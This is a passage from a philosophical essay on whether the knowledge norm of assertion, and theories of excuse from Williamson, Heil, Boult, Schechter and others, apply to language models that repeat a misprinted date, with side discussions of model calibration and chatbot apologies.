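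Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for attributing beliefs to language models, which Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, list as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applied to a model's belief that it knows something, these conditions would roughly require the model to be right more often when it claims to know than when it does not. Its claims to know would also have to be consistent with one another and about equally reliable across subjects, and they would have to affect what it does, for example whether it states a year without hedging or looks for another source.

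The evidence that models meet these conditions is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct, which suggests some self-knowledge, though today's models are very different. Freedman and Toni's own work from 2025 suggests that models cannot report their confidence in a way that satisfies the basic axioms of probability. Those axioms require, for example, that confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial add up to 100 percent. The two results are compatible, because a model's confidence might be higher on average when it is right even though its reports about related claims violate those axioms.

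Better confidence reports would help with only some versions of the bridge case. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 entries in the reference work are right, and that a model's confidence matches this rate. It will be 99.9 percent confident whether it copies a correct year or the misprint, so its reports won't distinguish the two. This is not an objection to DeRose, because a belief can be reasonable in both cases. The reports become informative when the text also contains a correction notice. If the model is still 99.9 percent confident that the year is 1931, its confidence is not reasonable.

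Being confident that an answer is right also differs from believing that one knows it. Someone holding a lottery ticket may be nearly certain that it lost but deny knowing that it did. So even if a model's confidence reports had an excellent record, they would not show that the model believes it knows the date. On DeRose's account, the verdict on the misprint depends on that belief, which is hard to define for a model and harder to detect.

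### Williamson's derivative norms

Williamson later developed a different account of excuses, based on dispositions, in "Justifications, Excuses, and Skeptical Scenarios", a paper written for the collection *The New Evil Demon*. Philosophers have been discussing the manuscript for about ten years. Williamson's *Publications in reverse chronological order* still listed it as forthcoming in November 2025, and the collection does not seem to have appeared since.

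Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, quotes the main definitions. They start from any norm, which Williamson calls N, and add two norms that derive from it:

- The primary norm, N, sets the standard. An example is "Keep your promises."
- The secondary norm, DN, requires a general disposition to comply with N. In the example, you should be the sort of person who keeps promises.
- The tertiary norm, ODN, requires you to do "what someone who complied with DN would do in the situation at issue". You should act as a promise-keeper would act, even if you aren't one.

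The numbering is slightly confusing because DeRose's secondary propriety and Williamson's tertiary norm have the same purpose, which is to describe what a speaker got right when she broke the primary norm.

Williamson thinks that norms generally give rise to secondary norms. If it is bad to break promises, it is also bad to be someone who readily breaks them, and to act as such a person would. These secondary norms have less force than the original. Someone who is willing to steal but never gets the chance has a bad disposition, but hasn't broken the law against theft.

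Boult adapts an example of Williamson's to show that someone can break the primary norm while complying with the tertiary one. Bill has promised to give you some money. Without his knowledge, you and Mary have disguised yourselves perfectly as each other, so he hands the money to Mary. Bill has broken the primary norm by not paying you, but he has complied with the tertiary norm by doing exactly what a promise-keeper would have done in his place. According to Williamson, this gives him an excuse, and he has a much better one if he is also a promise-keeper by disposition. Williamson doesn't claim that all excuses work this way. Someone who breaks a promise because he is distraught with grief has a different kind of excuse.

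Williamson counts an act as justified under a norm only if it complies with that norm, not if some other reason outweighed the norm. Bill's act was therefore excused but unjustified. He still owes you the money, and he should pay you when he learns about the disguises. If acting like a promise-keeper were enough to keep a promise, he would have nothing left to do. The tertiary norm would also lose its purpose, since we want people to act like promise-keepers because those who do usually keep their promises.

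By the same reasoning, the librarian broke the knowledge norm, did what a person disposed to assert only what she knows would have done, and should correct the date when she learns the truth. But the comparison is less persuasive here, because everyone agrees that Bill's promise required him to pay you and not just to try, while it is still disputed whether assertion requires knowledge. The framework would work equally well with a different primary norm.

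This proposal avoids Gerken's objection, because the child doesn't need to think about knowledge to do what someone disposed to act on knowledge would do when faced with a convincing apple. Boult mentions a further advantage, which a referee suggested. On a prominent view of blame, we blame people for not caring about the things that matter, not for failing to care about "what matters" under that description. A librarian who wants visitors to leave with the right dates cares about the right thing, even if she has never thought about a norm of assertion.

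### The scrambled thinker

The tertiary norm is flawed as worded, because anyone who has the general disposition that the secondary norm requires trivially complies with it, however badly she acts. Whatever she does is something that a person with that disposition does in that situation.

Williamson uses this feature in an example called Scrambler. A careful thinker has a general disposition not to believe contradictions. A device then disrupts her working memory, and she comes to believe that 179 is prime and that it is not. She still has her general disposition, since the device interfered with it only on this occasion, so her belief complies with the tertiary norm. But nobody would call the belief justified. Williamson concludes that complying with the tertiary norm does not justify a belief. He is arguing against philosophers who hold that a false belief can be justified if the believer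 formed it in about the best way available to her.

Jessica Brown uses a similar slip against Williamson's account of excuses. In a case that Heil quotes from her 2018 book, two people have promised to collect their grandmother from the airport at Christmas, and they arrive too late. Anna drives the route regularly and has never needed more than an hour. She allows an hour and a half, but a huge pile-up stops traffic in the town. Her relative has hardly ever driven the route and doesn't check how long it takes. While flirting at an office party, he persuades himself that half an hour will do, which is too little even in normal traffic. Anna has an excuse for her false belief about the journey, but he does not. Yet if he is usually a sensible believer, he literally complies with the tertiary norm, just as she does, so on Williamson's account he has an excuse too.

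Williamson acknowledges this difficulty in the manuscript, where he says that the condition may be "unhelpfully weak" because a person with a good disposition can have a blip and "do almost anything". One could respond by denying that the man at the party has the general disposition. Heil replies that nobody would have it if a rare lapse were enough to lose it.

The problem is that a good record excuses every lapse, which doesn't fit how we apply the primary norm. Williamson observes in *Non-Modal Normativity and Norms of Belief* that we judge promises and beliefs one by one. Otherwise, keeping a promise to break another promise would itself count as a violation. A norm for excuses should also let us assess each lapse separately.

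### Manifesting a disposition

The repair is to require the speaker to manifest the good disposition, not just to have it or to act as someone who has it would. A dry match is disposed to light when struck. In a jar of carbon dioxide it keeps that disposition but doesn't manifest it, because it won't light. The scrambling device likewise blocks the careful thinker's good disposition, so the contradictory belief she forms does not manifest it.

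This fits the way we normally use other people as models. A learner who asks what a good driver would do at an icy junction wants to know what good driving would lead someone to do there, not what a good driver would do after a blow to the head. The man at the party fails this test because wishful thinking does not manifest a disposition to know things. Anna passes because she relied on long experience of the route.

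But the repair undermines one of Williamson's arguments. He used Scrambler to argue that forming a belief in about the best available way does not justify it. His opponents can now reply that the scrambled thinker did not form her belief in nearly the best way. They can also insist that beliefs that do manifest a good disposition, such as the librarian's belief in the misprint, are justified. Williamson therefore needs another reason to call the librarian's belief merely excused.

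Boult reaches a version of the manifestation requirement by thinking about luck. Suppose Bill forgets about his promise and hands Mary the money because he feels like it. He does what a promise-keeper would have done, but only by chance, so he deserves no credit for it. Requiring Bill to be a promise-keeper as well would be too strict, because becoming one takes time, and someone who began to reform last week could surely have an excuse for paying a person in a perfect disguise.

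Boult proposes that a believer complies with the tertiary norm only by exercising a cognitive competence. At a minimum, this is a stable disposition to get things right, such as good eyesight or memory. Often it will also involve traits like conscientiousness and open-mindedness, which include caring about the truth. The child with the fake apple has an excuse because she used her eyes, which is how she comes to know about real apples. She doesn't need a settled character to have this excuse. The proposal also explains why having an excuse can reflect well on someone. Boult wants it to explain this because "she has an excuse" can sound like faint praise for a person who reasoned perfectly. Joshua Schechter goes further and objects that such a person did nothing that needs an excuse.

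Eyesight and memory have no obvious counterpart in morality, so the part of the account that covers the child does not seem to extend to promises. Williamson's framework was attractive partly because the same structure applied to promises, laws and beliefs. Boult accepts this limitation and thinks we shouldn't expect complete symmetry between those areas. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the account of excuses comes from outside epistemology.

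Heil instead divides the general disposition into particular ways of coming to know things, such as perception, deduction and reliable testimony. You have an excuse only if you used one of these ways and did what someone disposed to know things that way would have done. Each way must yield knowledge in normal conditions, which explains why excuses go with unusual circumstances. Similarly, we expect a security guard to stop thieves, but not to hold off a heavily armed gang.

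Heil's main example is a mathematician who is superb at proofs but gullible, short-sighted and bad at most other ways of finding things out. A colleague interrupts him during a proof, and he mixes up two variables without noticing and comes to believe something false. Heil thinks the mathematician has an excuse, and that his gullibility elsewhere is irrelevant. Heil seems right about the gullibility, but the interruption looks like a milder version of the scrambling device, and mixing up variables is not an exercise of skill at deduction. It might be better to say that the mathematician did not do what a skilled prover does, and that distraction is a different kind of excuse, like grief.

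Philosophers are still revising the framework. Larrauri Pertierra (2026), in *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms*, answers the complaint that Williamson's notion of excuse is too coarse to distinguish the ways a belief can be good or bad. It is difficult to add distinctions and still explain why so many people find reasonable false beliefs justified.

### The misprint, the warning and the invented date

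The accounts agree about the misprint, at least if models can have excuses, but disagree about lapses. In the table, the model that ignores a warning or invents a date is usually careful.

| What the excuse requires | Copies a misprint | Ignores a correction notice | Invents a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable belief that one knows (DeRose) | Excuse, if the model has such a belief | No excuse | No excuse |
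| Doing what someone with the good disposition would do, read literally (Williamson) | Excuse | Excuse | Excuse |
| Using a method that yields knowledge in normal conditions, as someone skilled in it would (Heil) | Excuse | No excuse, if the method includes reading corrections | No excuse |
| Exercising a competence, so that the good disposition is manifest (Boult) | Excuse | No excuse | No excuse |

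The case of the invented date comes up naturally with language models because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose someone asks a model about the bridge 100 times without giving it any document. The model replies 99 times that it doesn't know and once answers, "The bridge opened in 1931." On the literal reading of the tertiary norm, the model has an excuse for that answer, because it has the general disposition and so did what a model with that disposition did. This is like excusing a driver for running a red light because she usually stops. A model that invents a year in most runs has no such excuse, even if it gives the same answer with the same lack of evidence.

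On the manifestation reading, neither model has an excuse. The careful model's usual reply, "I don't know", manifests its good disposition, but the invented year does not. The careful model's record is still useful for deciding which model to use, but it is a fact about the model and doesn't excuse a particular answer.

Whether the model that ignored the correction notice has an excuse depends on how we describe its competence. If "copying dates from a good reference work" is a sufficient description, the model has an excuse, because it followed a method that yields knowledge in normal conditions. Heil can reply that he also asks what a person skilled in the method would do in the actual situation, and people who learn from reference works pay attention to the corrections printed in them. That seems right, but it relies on our judgement of what the skill includes, since neither Heil nor Boult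 offers a formula for deciding this.

The same issue affects the copied misprint. A system that repeats any date it finds, even one from an anonymous joke page, gives the same answer when it reads a good reference work as a model that distinguishes good sources from bad ones. But a person who repeated everything she read would not be exercising a competence to learn from books, even when she happened to pick up a good one. So a model that copies the misprint qualifies for an excuse only if it would have treated a worse source differently.

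### Dispositions that change with the prompt

Dispositions are a better basis than higher-order beliefs for judging models, partly because they don't require a model to have the concept of knowledge. Williamson applies norms of belief to very young children and animals, and treats a violation as a defect in the belief, without implying moral fault. A model's answer can likewise show a good disposition, or fail to, whether or not the model could ever have an excuse.

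An evaluator can also infer a model's dispositions from its behaviour, without relying on what the model says about itself. In Freedman and Toni's experiments, models chose between two options, such as drugs that differed in four attributes, including efficacy and safety, and then named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices on 100 new problems. But the models named the attribute that best explained their predicted choice only 61 percent of the time. This rate ranged from 37 to 85 percent across models and subjects.

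The models were fairly small and were choosing between options rather than stating facts. The researchers also describe their estimates as a reconstruction of what drove the choices, so some mismatches may be errors in the reconstruction. Even so, the models' choices were more orderly than their explanations, which is a reason to look for the bridge model's competence in how it handles different documents rather than in whether it claims to know.

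Dispositions are easier to test in models than in people. An evaluator can ask a model the same question hundreds of times and change one detail, such as the year in the entry, whether it has a correction notice, or whether it appears on a disreputable website. A human subject would soon notice the pattern. Such tests measure dispositions more directly than any single answer could.

However, what they measure may not be stable. If an operator tells a model to answer strictly from the document, it might repeat 1931 even when it would otherwise have questioned the date. The same model might catch the misprint if told to look for errors. It is not obvious which behavior reflects the model's real disposition. Freedman and Toni found the same overall pattern when they changed the order of the attributes and repeated the questions. But they also cite Rozen and colleagues (2025), who found that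 whether models seem to have consistent values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

People vary with their circumstances too. An archivist may be careful in her work but careless when she gossips, and we can still say that she was careful about the archive. Perhaps we should likewise attribute a disposition to a model only under a given set of instructions. But if we describe the circumstances narrowly enough, we can find a disposition to support any verdict. The model that invented a date could count as careful except when asked about bridges in exactly those words, or as reliably careless in just that case.

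To prevent this, an evaluator would have to choose the range of circumstances before looking at the answers. Heil's appeal to normal conditions suggests using the conditions in which people ordinarily use the model. That works fairly well for a model that answers from one reference work. What counts as normal is much less clear for a general-purpose model, whose next question may come from a historian who attaches a good source or from someone who pastes in a joke page as a test.

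## The objection that the speaker did nothing that needs an excuse

DeRose, Williamson and Heil disagree about what excuses the librarian who repeats the misprint, but they all treat her as needing an excuse. Igor Douven, who defends a rival norm, thinks she doesn't. Simion's *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility* quotes his view that someone who reports what looks like excellent evidence doesn't seem to have done anything that calls for an excuse, even if the report is false.

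Schechter (2017), in *No Need for Excuses*, agrees with Douven but admits that our intuitions about such cases are too unclear to settle the matter, so he looks for an argument instead.

### The same directions on three days

Smith knows his neighbourhood well. On Monday a passer-by asks him for the fastest way to Thayer Street, and he correctly tells her to turn right on Benefit Street and then left on Waterman Street. On Tuesday a water main breaks and closes Benefit Street. Smith hasn't heard about it, so when another passer-by asks, he gives the same directions. On Wednesday the street is open again, and he gives the same directions a third time.

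Smith knows the fastest route on Monday and Wednesday. On Tuesday he doesn't, because the route he recommends is blocked. Schechter's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On Tuesday, Smith is not merely blameless for giving the directions. He ought to give them, and we could criticise him for keeping quiet without a reason.
2. This "ought" is as strong on Tuesday as on the other two days.
3. If Smith broke a norm on Tuesday but had an excuse, the account of his excuse should explain both of these facts. It should also fit a general theory of norms, and not apply only to assertion.
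4. It is hard to see how any account could do all of this.
5. So we have reason to doubt that Smith broke a norm.

The first premise matters because an excuse for doing something doesn't usually imply that the person ought to have done it. Dana's stalled car excuses her for not picking up her friend at the airport, but it doesn't mean that she ought to have left her friend there. Schechter adds that a weaker premise would be enough, that it is good for Smith to answer.

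He supports the second premise with another pair of speakers. Jones glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and happens to show the right time, 2:05. Twin Jones glances at a working clock that shows the same time. On most views only Twin Jones knows what time it is, but if someone asks, both men seem to be under equal pressure to say "2:05".

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Schechter argues for it mainly by examining Williamson's derivative norms, which he considers the most sophisticated account. The knowledge norm only restricts what people may assert, so it never requires anyone to speak. Williamson could add a general duty to be helpful. A helpful person disposed to assert only what he knows would give the directions, so Smith would then have a derivative duty to give them. But Williamson says that derivative norms usually have less force than the norms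 they come from. Smith's duty to answer should therefore be weaker on Tuesday, but it doesn't seem to be.

### The same source on three days

In a similar case for a language model, the source is wrong for one day. Suppose the online edition of the reference work gives 1913 as the year the bridge opened. On Tuesday an editor accidentally changes it to 1931, and on Wednesday a colleague changes it back without posting a notice. A user asks the model when the bridge opened on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each time in a new conversation, so the model can't compare Tuesday's entry with Monday's. It answers 1913, 1931 and 1913.

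Smith gives the same answer every day, and it is false only on Tuesday, because the street has changed. The bridge doesn't change, and the answer about it is false only on Tuesday, because the speaker gives a different answer that day. This difference doesn't affect the argument, because both speakers handle the question in the same way every day.

Schechter's weaker premise avoids the claim that a model ought to answer, which may sound odd. An operator who set up the model to answer questions from the reference work would want a date on all three days, and would have as much reason to complain about a refusal on Tuesday as about one on Monday. The model has no information that would let it answer on Monday and Wednesday but hold back on Tuesday. The argument therefore applies to models even if nobody can blame them, whereas the theories of excuse it is meant to refute may not.

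### A separate duty to be helpful

Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that Smith has an excuse for saying something false and also has a duty to help people who ask him for directions.

Schechter first considers whether a duty of politeness explains why people should speak. It isn't enough, since "I'm very sorry, I can't help" is polite too. It also wouldn't explain why Jones should speak up on seeing a stranger frantically looking for a clock and asking other people, but not Jones, whether they have a watch. Helpfulness fits these cases better, but Schechter thinks that if it explains why people should speak, it may also explain the evidence for the knowledge norm and make the norm unnecessary.

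This worry seems exaggerated. It could be quite helpful to tell someone the likely route and add that you don't know it is right, yet "The fastest way is along Benefit Street, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. So helpfulness doesn't obviously explain the absurdity.

A more serious problem is that Smith's directions don't help anyone on Tuesday, because they send the passer-by to a closed street. If Smith has a duty to give them, it must be a duty to do what his evidence suggests will help.

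A better reply draws on an example of Simion's, in which you promise to meet your friend Ted for lunch, but your normally reliable secretary tells you the wrong time. You break your promise blamelessly. Simion uses the case to show that excuses for false assertions are nothing special, but it also bears on Schechter's argument. Suppose you have lunch with Ted on three days, and the secretary is wrong only about Tuesday, when she says one o'clock instead of noon. Given what you have heard, you ought to follow her instructions on Tuesday just as much as on the other days, and you would be equally open to criticism if you stayed at your desk on any of the three. Yet you still break your promise by arriving at one o'clock on Tuesday.

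Here "ought" can concern either what is best given the speaker's evidence or what is best given the facts. Someone who had heard about the broken water main would not say that Smith ought to send people down Benefit Street. If Smith had kept quiet on Tuesday, he would have been as unhelpful as on any other day, but the passer-by would have been no worse off. The equal strength that Schechter notices belongs to the evidence-based "ought", and a fact-based norm can exist alongside it. This fits Littlejohn's defence of excuses, which separates assessing a response from assessing the person who gave it.

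Schechter's argument still damages Williamson's account, because a weakened copy of the knowledge norm cannot explain why Smith's duty to answer is at full strength. But the argument doesn't show that Smith complied with the norm of assertion. The lunch case has the same pattern, and everyone agrees that you broke your promise in that case. Whether assertion resembles promising in this respect remains open.

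### Could any norm match blame?

Some defenders of the knowledge norm think it is hopeless to look for a norm that nobody could break blamelessly. Their argument uses Williamson's notion of luminosity. A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, you are in a position to know that it holds. Williamson argues that few conditions that interest philosophers are luminous.

A speaker can have inadequate grounds without being in a position to know it. Suppose the publisher of the reference work cuts its fact-checking slightly every month, until one entry in three is wrong. At some point the entries stop giving readers good enough grounds for repeating them. A reader who follows the decline can't tell exactly when this happens, because each month is so similar to the next. If she repeats an entry just after that point, she breaks the rival norm, which requires good grounds, without being in a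 position to know that she is breaking it. If this makes her blameless, then the rival norm can also be broken blamelessly, and the misprint is no special problem for the knowledge norm.

Jessica Brown's chapter *The norm of assertion and blame* (2019) criticises the inference from failures of luminosity (cases where a condition holds but the person isn't in a position to know that it does) to the conclusion that any norm can be broken blamelessly. It argues that this inference can't easily be repaired. Brown distinguishes several explanations of how someone can break a norm without deserving blame. Because each has its limits, defenders of the knowledge norm can't answer every counterexample by saying that the speaker broke the norm blamelessly.

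There are at least two reasons for caution about the argument. First, it assumes that people are blameless whenever they can't know that they are breaking a norm. But a reader who has watched a publisher abandon fact-checking might deserve blame for relying on it well before she could know that her grounds were inadequate. Second, even if people can break any norm blamelessly, it matters how often this happens. A norm that requires good grounds would be broken blamelessly in borderline cases, while the knowledge norm is broken blamelessly every time a careful speaker says something false, however strong her grounds.

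But perhaps we shouldn't want a norm to match blame closely. The rule that you should keep your promises matches it rather badly, since you can break a promise through no fault of your own when a secretary makes a mistake, a train is late or a car breaks down. Yet nobody proposes to replace that rule with one that says you should do what seems likely to keep your promises.

### Promises and bets

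McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, compares asserting to betting rather than promising. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on a horse that, on your evidence, has a 90 percent chance of winning. A £10 bet has an expected profit of 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £10 = £8, so it is a good bet even if the horse loses. Taking even odds on a horse with a 10 percent chance is a bad bet even if the horse wins.

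McKinnon concludes that we should distinguish the goal of a practice from its norm. The goal is what people try to achieve, and the norm gives them a rational plan for achieving it. In hockey, for example, the goal might be to score, and a sensible norm would be to take the shot you think is most likely to go in, because just telling players to score would be useless advice. Truth or even knowledge may be the goal of assertion, but McKinnon thinks philosophers who require either for proper assertion have mistaken the goal for the norm.

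In her main example, a new colleague asks when a departmental meeting starts. You have seen a memo giving the usual time, 3:30, so you say 3:30. Unknown to you, someone has just moved the meeting to 4:00 and has not yet sent a notice. On McKinnon's view, you asserted properly, although a true answer would have been better. The 1931 answer would likewise comply with the norm but miss the goal.

Simion uses the goal of assertion to argue for the opposite conclusion. She holds that norms serve the characteristic purposes of the practices they govern. Speed limits, for instance, help people arrive safely. The characteristic epistemic purpose of assertion is to give hearers true beliefs or, as Christoph Kelp argues, knowledge. A hearer who accepts a false statement gets neither, however good the speaker's grounds are. In nearly all cases, speakers can pass on knowledge only if they have it themselves.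 Simion therefore thinks it makes sense for a knowledge norm to govern assertion.

But the speed limit is a better example for McKinnon. Its purpose is safe travel, but it requires drivers to keep to a speed they can read from the dashboard. A careful driver who has an accident at 45 km/h has not broken a limit of 50. A norm that requires good grounds could serve the purpose of assertion in the same way, because people who follow it usually pass on truths. Schechter makes the related point that the purpose of assertion would also give Smith a reason to answer, since answering such questions tends to spread knowledge. That tendency is the same on all three days.

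McKinnon's argument also has a gap, because she assumes that a norm must give people a plan. "Keep your promises" is a norm, but it doesn't include a plan for keeping them. A practice can have a standard for success as well as rules about how to pursue it. So her distinction shows that a norm based on good grounds would be useful and that the value of truth does not by itself support the knowledge norm, but it doesn't show that falsehoods comply with the norm of assertion.

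### Norms that permit the misprint

Philosophers have proposed several norms that permit the 1931 answer, and the differences between them matter for models.

Douven holds that you should assert only what it is rational for you to believe. He starts from what he calls the zeroth law of rationality, which is that you should do something only if it is rational for you to do it. It follows that you should assert something only if it is rational for you to assert it. He adds that believing is asserting to oneself, and concludes that rational assertion requires rational belief. Simion points out that Williamson could accept all of this, because Williamson thinks it is rational to believe only what you know. The derivation favours Douven's norm only if false beliefs can be rational in the relevant sense, which is close to what the two sides were already arguing about.

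Jennifer Lackey also requires that the claim be reasonable to believe, but not that the speaker believe it. In her best-known example, Stella, a creationist teacher who recognises that the evidence supports evolution, tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks the assertion is proper. Simion replies that Stella still breaks the norm of assertion, but that her duties as a teacher outweigh it. Stella also breaks Kvanvig's version of the norm, which requires the speaker to have a justified belief.

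Lackey's version is easier to apply to language models than Kvanvig's, because an evaluator can judge whether the retrieved text made the 1931 date reasonable to believe without deciding whether the model believed it.

McKinnon's norm requires a speaker to have reasons for an assertion that are adequate for the context. Those reasons must be stronger in court than in casual conversation, and social and practical considerations also count. The norm even permits a teacher to assert something she knows is false, as when she teaches beginners the simple Bohr model of the atom. Repeating the misprint could therefore comply with the norm in casual conversation but not where a wrong date would have serious consequences.

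Turri looks for a position in between in *Knowledge and suberogatory assertion*. A suberogatory act is bad but permissible. Suppose you have ticket 117 in a government office, and an older woman with a painful hip asks to swap it for her ticket 122. Refusing would be within your rights and save you about ten minutes, but it would be better to agree. Turri suggests that reasonable false assertions have a similar status, though they are bad as assertions rather than morally bad, just as hitting the ball into the net is a bad shot in tennis but not against the rules. On this view, a speaker needs a reasonable belief to assert permissibly and knowledge to assert well.

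An evaluator who adopted the proposal could call the 1931 answer permissible while still rating it below a true one. But Turri admits that he does not explain why a good assertion requires knowledge. He offers the requirement as a hypothesis that accounts for how people talk.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that asserting something requires much less than good grounds. They think you should say the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion, and that belief requires little confidence. Suppose Liam thinks there is a 55 percent chance that John will bring Indian food for dinner, a 25 percent chance of Chinese, 15 percent of Thai and 5 percent of Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, it seems fine for Liam to answer, "He'll bring Indian." Liam could say with more confidence that John will bring something for dinner, but nobody would learn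 much from that. On this account, speakers trade accuracy against informativeness.

This norm easily permits a model to copy the misprint. It may also permit some answers that an evaluator wants to penalise. Without a document, a model might estimate that 1931 is the most likely year for a bridge of that type, with a probability of 10 percent. It could reasonably give that answer in a quiz, but someone writing a history of the bridge needs a more reliable one. Mandelkern and Dorst allow the balance between accuracy and informativeness to vary with the situation, so an evaluator has to decide what situation the model is in before applying the norm.

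Schechter goes furthest and suspects that there is no norm specific to assertion, only general principles about what is helpful to say. In his example, Robinson believes from wishful thinking that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, and says so when someone asks about life beyond Earth. Schechter thinks Robinson's belief is defective but his assertion is proper. He compares the assertion to a valid inference from unjustified premises, where the thinker made her mistake before she drew the inference. He acknowledges that few philosophers agree. If he is right, a model that ignores a correction notice makes its mistake in handling the text, not in giving the answer. An evaluator could still penalise that mistake, but not as a violation of a norm of assertion.

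### Lotteries and "p, but I don't know that p"

Any rival to the knowledge norm must account for two kinds of sentence that seem to support that norm. One is "My ticket did not win", said before the organisers announce the result. The other is "p, but I don't know that p".

| What the norm requires | Is the copied misprint compliant? | "My ticket did not win" | "p, but I don't know that p" |
|---|---|---|---|
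| Knowledge | No | Improper, because odds alone don't give knowledge | Improper, because nobody can know it |
| Good grounds for belief | Yes | Improper only if odds alone are not good grounds | Improper only if nobody can have good grounds for it |
| Adequate reasons for the context | Yes, in most contexts | Depends on when odds alone are adequate reasons | Needs an explanation of why the reasons are inadequate in every context |
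| Good grounds to be permissible, knowledge to be good | Yes, but it is a bad assertion | Bad, and impermissible if belief is unreasonable | The speaker admits to asserting badly |
| Belief, which may be weak | Yes | Proper in many contexts | Needs a separate rule |

Lotteries are a problem for norms based on good grounds because a reference work may be much more likely to be wrong than a lottery ticket is to have won. If a 99.9 percent reliable entry gives the librarian good enough grounds, it is hard to see why a 99.9999 percent chance that a ticket lost does not. Douven replies that purely statistical evidence does not make it rational to believe that a particular ticket lost, and Simion accepts this reply. But then "good grounds" can't simply mean a high probability of being right. An evaluator who adopted Douven's norm would have to look at where a model's confidence came from as well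 as how high it was.

Mandelkern and Dorst instead argue that nothing is wrong with most lottery assertions. When Miriam says that she has bought a lottery ticket instead of saving for retirement, her friend can reasonably tell her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" This persuasive example confirms that lotteries are weak evidence for the knowledge norm.

Sentences of the form "p, but I don't know that p" are harder for the rival accounts to explain. In 2006 Douven suggested that they sound odd because we rarely hear them. He later dropped this explanation, because "John seeks a unicorn" is also rare and doesn't sound odd in the same way. In 2009 he argued that nobody can rationally believe these sentences because, given a few plausible principles about belief, anyone who did would have degrees of confidence that break the rules of probability.

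Simion has two objections. First, the proof takes some work, whereas ordinary speakers hear at once that something is wrong. Second, the fact that nobody may assert a sentence doesn't explain why it sounds contradictory, since nobody may assert "2 + 2 = 5" and that just sounds false. On the knowledge norm, the speaker gives the impression that she knows p by asserting it, and then denies that she knows it. On Douven's norm, she gives the impression only that it is rational for her to believe p. Someone with an irrational fear of flying might say, without contradicting herself, that it is rational for her to believe that flying is the safest way to travel but that she doesn't believe it.

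According to Turri, someone who says "p, but I don't know that p" is admitting that she is asserting badly as she does it, which puzzles people just as knowingly acting against one's better judgement does. This explanation works about as well as the knowledge norm's, but only if we grant that good assertion requires knowledge.

Mandelkern and Dorst think the knowledge norm doesn't explain these sentences properly either. They imagine a game show contestant who says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The host tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." Each statement is fine by itself, but it sounds wrong to combine them as "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it started in 1760." If the only trouble were that she asserts something she doesn't know, her answer alone should sound just as bad. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost"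 sounds wrong too, and hardly anyone thinks speakers should assert only what they would bet their lives on.

Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively propose a rule that while you assert something, you should act as if you were absolutely certain of it. They call the rule "deeply puzzling" and admit that it does little more than describe the pattern. A defender of the knowledge norm can say that the contestant is guessing rather than asserting. They fairly reply that this defense needs an independent test for assertion, since otherwise the norm holds only because its defenders refuse to count exceptions. But the host has explicitly asked for a guess, so the contestant's answer is a poor model for a flat reply to someone who wants to know a date.

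So the knowledge norm's rivals can account for lottery cases, and they give a more natural verdict on careful speakers who have false information. The knowledge norm still has a simpler explanation of "p, but I don't know that p", although the game show case suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

### Taking it back and saying sorry

When the librarian learns that the bridge opened in 1913, she should stop saying 1931. Kvanvig thinks that what she should say next is evidence about the norm of assertion. If she had good grounds for the date, she should take back what she said, but she need not apologise for having said it. If she made the date up, she should also apologise for saying it. Kvanvig concludes that she breaks the norm only if she made the date up, because the norm governs the act of asserting and not the content.

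Simion replies that nobody can take back the content alone. The proposition that the bridge opened in 1931 commits nobody to anything until someone asserts it, promises it or performs some other speech act with it. To withdraw the commitment, the librarian has to take back her whole assertion. Simion thinks this suggests that something was wrong with the assertion.

But people sometimes withdraw from commitments they were right to make. You might promise to come to a party and then have to work late. Simion answers that in this case you don't take the promise back. Your original reason for going, perhaps that your partner wanted to, is still good, but something more important has come up. When the librarian learns about the misprint, her original reason for saying 1931 no longer holds. Simion compares her to someone who agrees to marry a person because she thinks he loves her, and then learns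 he doesn't. By contrast, someone who divorces after twenty happy years need not take back having agreed to marry.

The contrast is real, but it doesn't settle which norm is correct. A philosopher who requires only good grounds can say that the librarian no longer has good grounds for the claim, so she can't keep standing by it. McKinnon can say that the assertion missed its goal. Both would expect her to retract it, and so would a defender of the knowledge norm. Likewise, a model that keeps giving 1931 after a user shows it the newspaper from 1913 commits a new fault on any of these views, whether or not its first answer was a fault.

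Apologies aren't much better evidence. Schechter rejects the knowledge norm but thinks this argument against it fails, because people with a good excuse usually don't owe an apology. Defenders of the norm should therefore expect no apology in such cases. People also say "sorry" without admitting fault. The librarian might well say, "Sorry, the book had it wrong", and mean only that she regrets the mix-up.

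The test is even less useful for chatbots. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that his trust was important to it, before he had said what the answer was about. Chatbots tend to produce apologies in response to any complaint, justified or not, so an apology for the 1931 answer would not be evidence that the answer broke a norm.

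Magnus and his co-authors argue that chatbots can offer at most a rote apology, like the recording you hear on hold with your bank. A serious apology accepts responsibility and commits the speaker to doing better, and they think chatbots lack the linguistic and moral agency for this. Retractions are different. Magnus and his co-authors explain that treating a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions can be useful because it directs our attention to the world. A user who sees the model replace 1931 with 1913 learns something about the bridge, while an apology invites the user to imagine something about the chatbot.

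They allow that apologies from better systems could carry information. Such a system might apologise more strongly for worse mistakes and refuse to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. Its designers would then have to decide what counts as wrong. If they followed Kvanvig, the system would correct the copied misprint without apologising and would apologise only for a date it had made up. A chatbot that apologises after every complaint will apologise in both cases, and also to a user who wrongly objects to the date 1913.

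## What people and language models judge about reasonable false statements

Both sides of this debate claim that ordinary speakers agree with them. Since 2013, researchers have tested such claims by asking people about invented speakers much like the librarian. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### "Should she say it?"

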